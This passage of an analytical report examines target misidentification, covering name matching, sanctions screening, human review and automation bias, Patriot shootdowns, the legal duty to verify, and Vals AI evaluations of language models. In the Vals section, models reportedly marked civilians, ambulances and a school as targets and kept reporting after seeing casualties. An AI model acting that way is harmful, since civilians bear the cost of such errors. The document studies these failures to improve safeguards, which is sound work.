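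Many benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving out common names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) excluded researchers with common names from a test of factual knowledge because several people might share a name. This is sensible for measuring how much a model knows, but it removes the people a model is most likely to confuse.

*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method that guesses a person's nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same or a similar name. Famous namesakes are a reasonable cue to nationality because namesakes often come from the same country, but a shared name cannot show which namesake a report is about.

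### Fewer false matches in sanctions screening

Language models can also prevent false matches. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, compared them with the fuzzy matching that banks use to check customers against the US Treasury's sanctions lists. The study used 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the lists, covering ten Western countries, and compared each with an identical entry, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a near miss that should not. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co." The researchers used GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses, and reviewed the results.

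Each model scored 2,756 comparisons from 0 to 100, using a prompt that explained the task and gave a few examples. On average, four large models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true ones. Four smaller models cut false matches by 80%. Fuzzy methods mainly compare letters, so they gave variants and near misses similar scores. Language models have learned that "Ltd" means "Limited" and that 12 and 123 Chestnut Street are different addresses.

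The language models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using simple matching for clear cases and a language model only for uncertain ones, which cut the time by 45% without losing accuracy.

These results apply to organisations and addresses, because the researchers left out personal names to avoid transliteration. The results do not show that a model can tell whether Khaled and Khalid are the same man. Half the comparisons in the test were true matches, whereas very few bank customers are on a sanctions list.

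Better name comparison also cannot separate two people or companies with exactly the same name. The study counted identical names as correct matches, which is reasonable for a test of spelling but would be wrong for the two Cedar Star companies. Suppose a bank has 1,000 false alerts, 600 from similar names and 400 from identical ones. A model that removes 92% of the similar-name alerts leaves 48 of them, but all 400 identical-name alerts remain, so the total falls by only 55%. Clearing the rest requires another fact, such as a birth date.

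OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) predicts that language models will increasingly use such facts. OpenSanctions supplies sanctions data, so it has a commercial interest in the change, but it is right that people identify one another by context. Friends explain which Stephen they mean by naming his school, not his tax number. The two Kims show the risk of this method, since people who share a school or laboratory also share much of their context.

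### The Vals AI tests

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI tested current models on target images. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises covering 14 models from eight developers. The exercises mainly tested whether models would help with such tasks, and accuracy was secondary.

For the first exercise, Vals built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. It saved images from almost 200 camera positions and asked models to mark targets in them. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Vals had built the scene, so it knew what everyone in it was meant to be, but models may respond differently to real footage.

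In a simulated drone survey, models reported whether people were visible. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw an image of the aftermath. Most models kept reporting after seeing casualties. The test measures willingness to continue more than ability to identify targets, because a report that people are visible can be accurate whether they are soldiers or farmers.

The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the American strike on the school. Vals asked the models to mark and rank targets in an area that included the school and the neighbouring military complex. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports, from Vals' charts, that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials when Vals stated the task plainly. Three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and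 GPT-6 Luna, never marked it.

With 32 trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%, and a model that never marked the school in 32 trials could still mark it about one time in ten. More trials would narrow these ranges, but they would not show how a model treats schools other than the one in Minab. Comparing the school with ordinary houses beside the base would help show whether Opus 5.5 marks almost everything in the area or responds to something about the school itself.

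IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports the 69% result alongside the real strike. But Opus 5.5 came out after the February strike, so its result cannot show what, if anything, an earlier version of Claude did in Maven.

Vals AI states that it did not test how accurately the models pick out targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how well they would work inside the US military's systems, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes. A deployed model might see a target record and a no-strike list as well as the image. These would often help, but the official record for this school wrongly called it a military site. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test such systems under the conditions in which armed forces use them. It also notes that the US military had used machine vision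 in targeting since 2021, well before language models, so tests of language models cover only part of the software.

### Why a model might never mark the school

A model can reach the seemingly good score of zero by refusing the task, overlooking the building or recognising it as a school. Only the last shows that the model can identify a protected building. Refusal may be the right response to such a request, but it does not show what the model can identify.

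Refusal is a plausible explanation for at least some of the zeros. Vals AI calls refusals uncommon overall, but Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that only about half the models identified targets as soon as Vals asked. The score for a model that does mark the school is ambiguous in the same way:

share of trials with the school marked = share answered × share of answers that mark it

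A model could score 69% by always answering and marking the school in 69% of its answers, or by refusing 31% of the time and marking the school whenever it answers. The second case would be a much worse result for identification.

Evaluators could help separate the explanations by giving the model the same task with a picture of a base that has no school nearby, and by asking it, without mentioning targets, what the school building is.

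| Why the school is unmarked | Likely result for a base alone | Likely answer about the building |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No marks | Right or wrong |
| Overlooked building | Marks on the base | Vague or missing |
| Visible signs of a school | Marks on the base | A school |
| Memory of the news | Marks on the base | A school, even with the playground edited out |

The last row matters because the strike was reported worldwide, so a recent model's training data may include it. Such a model could avoid marking this school as a target but still mark one that is absent from its training data.

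A blogger's experiment offers limited evidence of how current models respond to target images. For *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, Penn gave five models an unlabelled satellite image of the school's location and asked them to describe it and, in particular, to report any military or police activity. He scored Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as seeing a military or police site, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus as not seeing one. Qwen also identified the exact site.

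Penn concluded that three of the four American models would have agreed to bomb the school. That conclusion goes far beyond his evidence. He reports one result per model, his question suggested a military answer, and describing a site as military is not recommending an attack. The experiment is an anecdote, useful mainly as a reason to check whether models recognize the place.

### Misleading surroundings

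The Vals results also do not show why Opus 5.5 marked the school. The model may have responded to the nearby base, the surrounding wall, the shape of the roof or the open yard. The building had once belonged to the base, so it may look like a military building from above. The wording of the task could have contributed too, since a request to mark targets implies that there are some.

Research on everyday photographs suggests that surroundings can have a large effect. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 listed things that often appear near it. Detection software then found the photographs in which each of these things was most and least evident. The researchers asked the models whether the original object was there.

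Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to report a hydrant that was not there when the picture showed a street. The table gives averages across many kinds of object in a standard collection of photographs.

| | Object present: recognised with the cue / without it | Object absent: wrongly reported with the cue / without it |
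|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% |

Qwen3.5, released in 2026, made fewer false reports than the two older models, but the cue still made false reports more than 20 times as likely. Instructions helped little. When the researchers told LLaVA 1.6 to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, its false reports on another set of images rose from 12.5% to 24.6%.

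The figures probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, because Hosseini and colleagues tested many cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. The photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse might be partly hidden or an unusual colour. All five models they tested are small or inexpensive. Nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to a frontier model analysing a satellite image, but a base could plausibly affect how a model identifies a school in the way that a street affects how it identifies a hydrant.

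### Image pairs that would isolate the cue

Hosseini and colleagues sort images into four groups, with and without the object and with and without the cue. The same design would work for schools and barracks, with closeness to a base as the cue. Suppose a model marked buildings as targets at these invented rates:

| | Beside a base | On a residential street |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 90% | 60% |
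| School | 70% | 10% |

Putting a school beside a base raises its rate by 60 percentage points, and replacing that school with a barracks raises the rate by only another 20. Both the rows and the columns of the table differ, so the model uses building type as well as location, but near a base it relies much more on location.

To test other cues, researchers could edit one feature of an image at a time, such as removing the wall between the school and the base, painting over the playground, or replacing the base with farmland. For the reason Yang and colleagues give, they would also need harmless edits of about the same size, such as changing the crops in a distant field. If the harmless edits change the result as often as removing the wall does, the wall is not a special cue. Some cues may matter only in combination. A wall might have a large effect beside a base but none on a residential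 street, so researchers should vary the wall and its surroundings together as well as separately.

Pairs of real images avoid the traces that editing can leave. Minab provides one such pair, the satellite images from before and after the school gained its own wall and entrances. The correct answer changed between the two, so a model that marked the building equally often in both would not be responding to the visible signs of the change. Other schools in former barracks would make better test cases, because news coverage of them is less likely to be in the models' training data.

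## Human review of machine recommendations

Armed forces that use decision-support systems count on human reviewers to notice and reject mistaken recommendations, such as a school marked as a target, before they cause harm. The protection this provides depends largely on whether the reviewers have any evidence that the machine lacked.

### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose software had nominated the feed warehouse in the Cedar Star case because its name matched the front company's. The reviewer's screen shows the name, the address and a munitions code that somebody entered because of the match. The reviewer compares the name with the informant's report, finds that they agree, and approves the target. This approval relies on the same evidence as the nomination, the matching name. The owner's tax number would be new evidence, because it could contradict the match.

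Reviewers can catch some errors from the displayed data alone, such as coordinates in the sea, but their success with those errors is a poor guide to how well they catch others. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors in a test would be expected to miss 20 of 100 wrong recommendations. But if 70 of the 100 look convincing in the displayed data, as the warehouse did, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those, at least 63 errors will remain.

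| Wrong recommendations | Number | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing in the displayed data | 70 | 10% | 63 |
| Visibly doubtful | 30 | 100% | 0 |
| All | 100 | 37% | 63 |

The reviewer may be as careful now as during the test. The same two catch rates would give a score of about 80% if only 22 of every 100 test errors were convincing. Shortcuts tend to produce convincing errors because the cue that misled the machine also appears on the reviewer's screen and looks right there. Fluent text may make this worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

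A second reviewer looking at the same screen would help little. If that person caught 10% of the remaining 63 errors, about 57 would be left. If the first reviewer could instead look up who owns each building, and caught half of the 63 errors that way, about 32 would be left.

Reviewers need time to look things up. Opinio Juris puts the pace of American targeting in Iran at roughly 1,000 targets a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 333 hours, which would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, and at that rate one person could review all 1,000 targets in under six hours. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the friction AI removes from targeting gives people room for doubt, verification and legal assessment.

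A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, which means little if a refusal requires a written justification and an approval requires only a click. The default when nobody answers matters too, because an overloaded reviewer delays attacks if strikes need approval, but lets mistakes through if strikes go ahead unless somebody objects.

Finally, the reviewer has to know what the machine does not check. Before the Minab strike, staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data, not knowing that it didn't check for this.

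### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest experiment on how people use such advice in a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to look.

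In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

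Changing an answer is often the right thing to do, so the experiment is better evidence of who takes advice in general than of who takes bad advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. They also committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion. A person reviewing a target list usually sees the machine's answer first, which may make independent judgement harder, so the experiment could understate automation bias in that setting.

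Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

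Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. It may, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were much better at the task than the comparison group, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for such differences.

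Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that unwarranted distrust, known as algorithm aversion, was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

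The design also could not test whether the absence of a warning reassures people, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Deciding whether to shoot

Other experiments have asked people to approve or carry out simulated attacks. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with it. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants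 were given more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software. It does not show that they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the main result is how often they approved recommendations. A reviewer who refused one machine recommendation in five at random would approve fewer strikes, but the same share of those strikes would be mistaken. More detail could even do harm, because an explanation that lists the inputs to a shortcut, such as a shared name and a shared group chat, will make a wrong recommendation look better supported.

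Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. Its findings also conflict with what some officers said about Lavender. Both accounts could be accurate, because an experiment cannot easily reproduce weeks of work on long lists with commanders demanding more targets.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol, watched 12 videos of about 20 seconds each, and clicked to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those of object-recognition software. The cadets showed no statistically significant difference in how often they decided correctly with right labels, wrong labels or no labels.

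The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels, perhaps partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. This protected them from wrong labels but also kept them from benefiting from correct ones. In one set of videos, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the approaching person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

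Another pair of experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite. People identified targets in a simulation and then received random advice from a robot. The advice lowered their accuracy by about 20%. They were more willing to reverse an identification of an enemy than one of a civilian, so bad advice was less likely to persuade them to attack a civilian than to spare an enemy.

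These results may conflict less than they seem. People in the robot experiments were less confident when their first answer was wrong, and more inclined to change it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed advice more often in the harder rounds. The Australians, by contrast, could watch the person. If people rely on a machine most when their own evidence is weak, automation bias should be a greater danger for an analyst reviewing a database match for a building they have never seen than for someone who can observe the target directly.

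### The Patriot and the Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

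The computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification transponder. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world. When the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met those criteria. The crew's radar display then showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

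The rule was a shortcut, since a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment can also descend towards a radar without answering. People had programmed its criteria, and nobody has suggested that a model learned them from data. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but did not focus on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

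The crew also had very little independent evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The missing reply was already one of the criteria behind the symbol, so it was not independent confirmation, though it may have seemed to be.

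The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the flight, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

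The crew followed their rules of engagement, so blaming the error on their automation bias alone would be misleading. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when an organisation's standing procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. It found that the encrypted identification system had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share data well. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside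 the nine real missiles.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system probably stopped all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slower crews might have missed some.

A second shootdown showed that an extra review step can fail if the reviewer misunderstands the machine. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a "second look" before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as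 it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added similar incidents to their training, but in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short.

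### When machine assistance helps

People also misidentify targets on their own, and a machine can sometimes correct them. The USS Vincennes's system recorded that the airliner was climbing, while a sailor reported that it was descending. At Kunduz, a program that compared the gunship's target coordinates with the no-strike list could have found the match that headquarters staff missed.

Human review helps most when the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose a strike needs approval from both an analyst and the software, and each wrongly approves 10 of every 100 civilian buildings. If their errors are independent, both will approve only one building in 100. All ten could be approved if both rely on the same outdated label, and all ten will be if the analyst simply accepts the software's recommendations. Requiring both approvals also rejects more real targets. If each independently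 recognises 90% of real targets, both will approve only 81%.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and machines working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them can help only if people know when to follow the machine and when to overrule it. Hawley argues that crews learn this from experience and from practice on difficult cases. In targeting, a disagreement should also stop the strike until somebody resolves it with new evidence, since otherwise the more confident or senior side will tend to win.

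Software could also give reviewers more time. The Pentagon says new tools, including a layer of civilian information for Maven, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an army exercise. Opinio Juris objects that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. If a check used to take 100 minutes and now takes three, staff could spend the other 97 investigating doubtful sites, or approve more than 30 times as many targets. Those investigations would need people, and the Pentagon centre that developed the tools shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

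Hawley accepts that some situations require almost full automation, such as an attack by so many ballistic missiles that human operators could not keep up. That argument is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings, because an analyst can usually spend 20 minutes finding out who owns a warehouse without losing the target.

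## Checks on identities and target records

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but it does not prescribe how. Armed forces, lawyers and software companies have proposed checks, each of which works against some kinds of misidentification but not others.

### The duty to verify

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to places normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, when there is doubt about whether they are contributing to military action. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

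The Protocol does not define how much doubt is needed for either presumption to apply. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It did not attach this condition to the presumption about places such as schools.

The presumptions do little to prevent errors caused by surface cues, because such cues tend to remove doubt. An analyst who finds a naval code in a database that is usually right has no reason to consider the presumption in Article 52. The duty to verify matters more for these errors because it applies even when nobody has doubts.

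Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds both countries anyway. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law required attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. The July 2023 revision reversed this position by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

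The revision puts the burden on the attacker, but even a false database entry is "information available at the time". The Minab entry indicated a naval building, so a planner who relied on it could claim to have followed the new rule. The claim would fail only if the planner also had a duty to check the entry.

The legal researcher Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a failure to verify is not in itself a war crime, but that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She writes that the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to deny that the planners at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That conclusion seems too strong for a planner who believed the label, but reasonable for a commander who bypassed a warning about it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human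 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Whether a check was feasible at Minab

A check is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that checking the school was feasible because journalists identified it using only public sources. Bo adds that recent satellite imagery clearly showed that it was a school. Gbele also cites a New York Times report that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is outdated, officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. If so, checking newer imagery was already part of normal procedure.

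The main objection is hindsight. The journalists knew which building to look at, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets for the first day. Public searches are also risky, since a sudden interest in one Iranian town could reveal where an attack was coming. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal gave some support to the planners' side. It reasoned that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if those precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases. It also advised against a criminal investigation of the Belgrade embassy bombing.

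The number of targets is a weaker excuse for not checking them than it seems. Even if each check took 20 minutes, 42 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The school had been on a target list for years, and the United States chose the day the war began. Analysts could also have downloaded maps and pictures of the whole country in advance, without revealing which towns interested them.

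Much of the disagreement is about whether a shortage of time counts as a circumstance if the attacker created it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted by MyJoyOnline, says that putting speed and scale first leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". If a self-imposed pace could excuse a missing check, each faster targeting system would weaken the duty to verify. Lack of time is a better excuse for not checking a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes than for not checking a building on a fixed list. On the public evidence, checking the school was feasible, although the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may contain facts that change this conclusion.

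Gbele also argues that commanders must assess the reliability of the software that shapes their information, and that having a person make the final decision is not enough. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, that person may have seen only the old label.

### Eight checks on one record

A hypothetical target record called "Garrison Annex 4" has the category code for a military store. An analyst last looked at the building eight years ago. Six years ago the army moved out and the town opened a nursery school there, which local people still call the Garrison. The school built a playground last spring. When a war begins, planners find the record in their database.

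If 1% of military sites change use each year, a label that was correct eight years ago still has a 92% chance of being right. The building's military name doesn't raise that probability, because the building would have kept the name whether or not the army stayed. Suppose also that 1% of military sites have a playground, since some bases house families, and that 30% of former military buildings have one. Seeing the playground then divides the odds that the building is military by 30, which lowers the probability from 92% to about 28%.

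The table sets out eight checks that could have brought the change to the planners' attention. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent identifier | Two people or places with the same name | A change in how the right building is used | Minutes if on file, days if someone must ask |
| Proof that sources are independent | Copies mistaken for confirmation | A single original source that is wrong | A minute when entering data, hours later on |
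| Expiry date | Old labels | Labels that were wrong from the start, if staff renew them unchecked | About half an hour per renewal |
| Recent imagery | Changes visible from above | Changes indoors | 10 to 30 minutes, or days under cloud |
| Link to analysts' notes | Corrections that somebody has written down | Changes that nobody noticed | Months to build, then minutes per note |
| No-strike list update | Protected places that somebody has reported | Unreported places | Seconds to compare, but constant upkeep |
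| Reviewer who argues against the identification | Innocent explanations the team has ignored | Errors that the available evidence cannot reveal | An hour or more per target |
| Machine-readable emblem | Marked hospitals and ambulances | Places with no emblem | Seconds to read, but years to introduce |

A second identifier prevents many errors in identifying people, as birth dates did in Secure Flight, and would also have separated the two Cedar Star companies. For the annex, the obvious second identifier, its coordinates, would not reveal the error, because the name and coordinates belong to the same building. The planners have the right building but are wrong about what it is, so they need a second fact about its present use, such as the name on the electricity account.

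To show that sources are independent, staff must record where each piece of information came from. Suppose three databases list an annex as a military store, but all three entries trace back to one analyst's observation eight years ago. Staff should count them as one source. The annex may still be a military store rather than a school, but the three matching entries are no stronger evidence of that than the original observation.

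Tracing is harder with secret sources, because agencies hide their informants' identities even from one another. An officer with access to the files behind two reports could at least certify whether the reports have different origins. In the Takhar case, such a check might have shown whether the several sources the military cited all depended on the same SIM card.

With a five-year expiry date, the annex would have gone back to an analyst three years ago. A shorter limit adds fairly little extra work. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, 1% of the sites change use each year, and each renewal takes half an hour and corrects any error.

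| Entries expire after | Renewals a year | Hours of work a year | Wrong labels at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 500 | about 490 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 2,500 | about 100 |

Shortening the expiry period from ten years to two would remove about 390 wrong labels and add 2,000 hours of work a year, slightly more than one full-time job. This benefit disappears if staff renew entries without looking at the sites, so a renewal should require a new observation with its own date. The expiry must also be hard to override. If CNN's account of Minab is right, commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence to save time. A system could block an expired entry from the strike list until a named officer gives a reason for using it.

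A recent satellite picture would show the playground, but the analyst would still have to notice it and know that it matters. If the play area were indoors, the picture would show an ordinary roof and yard. Drone footage of the gate on a weekday morning would then be more useful because it would show children arriving, but collecting it would take an aircraft and several hours.

The expiry date and the recent picture work much better together than separately. An analyst who receives an expired entry without a new picture may simply confirm the old label. But if the entry has no expiry date, nobody may think to order a new picture of a site that the database lists as a military store.

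Somebody may already have recorded the change, as an American analyst did at Minab in 2019. Connecting analysts' notes to the target database would bring such a correction to the planners, but this is also a record-linkage problem, because a note about "the nursery in the old barracks" does not contain the words "Garrison Annex 4". Matching by location, say within 50 metres, would find the note, along with some about neighbouring sites. Reading an irrelevant note takes a minute or two, so a loose match makes sense here. An unanswered note should block approval, since planners in a hurry could otherwise leave it unread.

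The no-strike list would protect the annex if the people who maintain it regularly compared it with school registers, public maps and the locations that aid organisations supply. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Planners can't tell from a missing outline whether anyone has checked the building. Marking unchecked buildings in a different colour would show them.

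A reviewer assigned to argue against the identification should first list what they would expect to find if the site were a school. It would probably have a play area, a gate onto the street and visitors at regular hours, and it might appear on a public map. The reviewer then looks for these signs in sources outside the target folder. Colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects to every target, so a unit could occasionally add a record it knows to be wrong and see whether the reviewer finds the error.

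### Emblems that software can read

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and places that the Geneva Conventions protect, mainly medical ones. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article suggests that the emblems are missing from the training data of military models, or that the models treat them as background.

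It proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, a regional commander would also have to certify that it had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The case for the emblem tests is strong, because an emblem is a surface cue that the law has deliberately tied to protection, and computer vision can easily recognise a large red cross.

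The emblem would not help the annex, however, because a school is not normally entitled to display it. Many aid organisations use their own logos instead. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen although its vehicles were visibly marked. Paint can also be hard to see at night or through an infrared camera.

A signal that sensors can read directly could solve the visibility problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross is exploring a new kind of emblem to reduce the risks from autonomous weapons, but according to Just Security, the existing proposals are too technically demanding to be widely adopted. A radio signal would also reveal a hospital's position to anyone who wanted to attack it, and fighters could copy the signal unless it carried proof of who issued it.

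Fighters can misuse painted emblems too, though the law forbids it. This is a reason to have a person investigate suspicious cases, but not to build software that ignores emblems. If the emblem only stops the software from recommending a strike, commanders can still attack an ammunition lorry disguised as an ambulance once they have other evidence of what it is.

### The US civilian harm programme and its cuts

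Several of these checks were part of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike. The plan included measures against target misidentification and confirmation bias. Allam (2026) writes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that it called for deeper planning before an attack, such as real-time mapping of where civilians were. Human Rights Watch credits US forces with using several intelligence sources and having teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target.

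The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam, whose sources include more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. These sources also said that the administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people and places that forces may target. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the team working to reduce civilian harm at Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, shrank from ten people to one. One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 21 working days.

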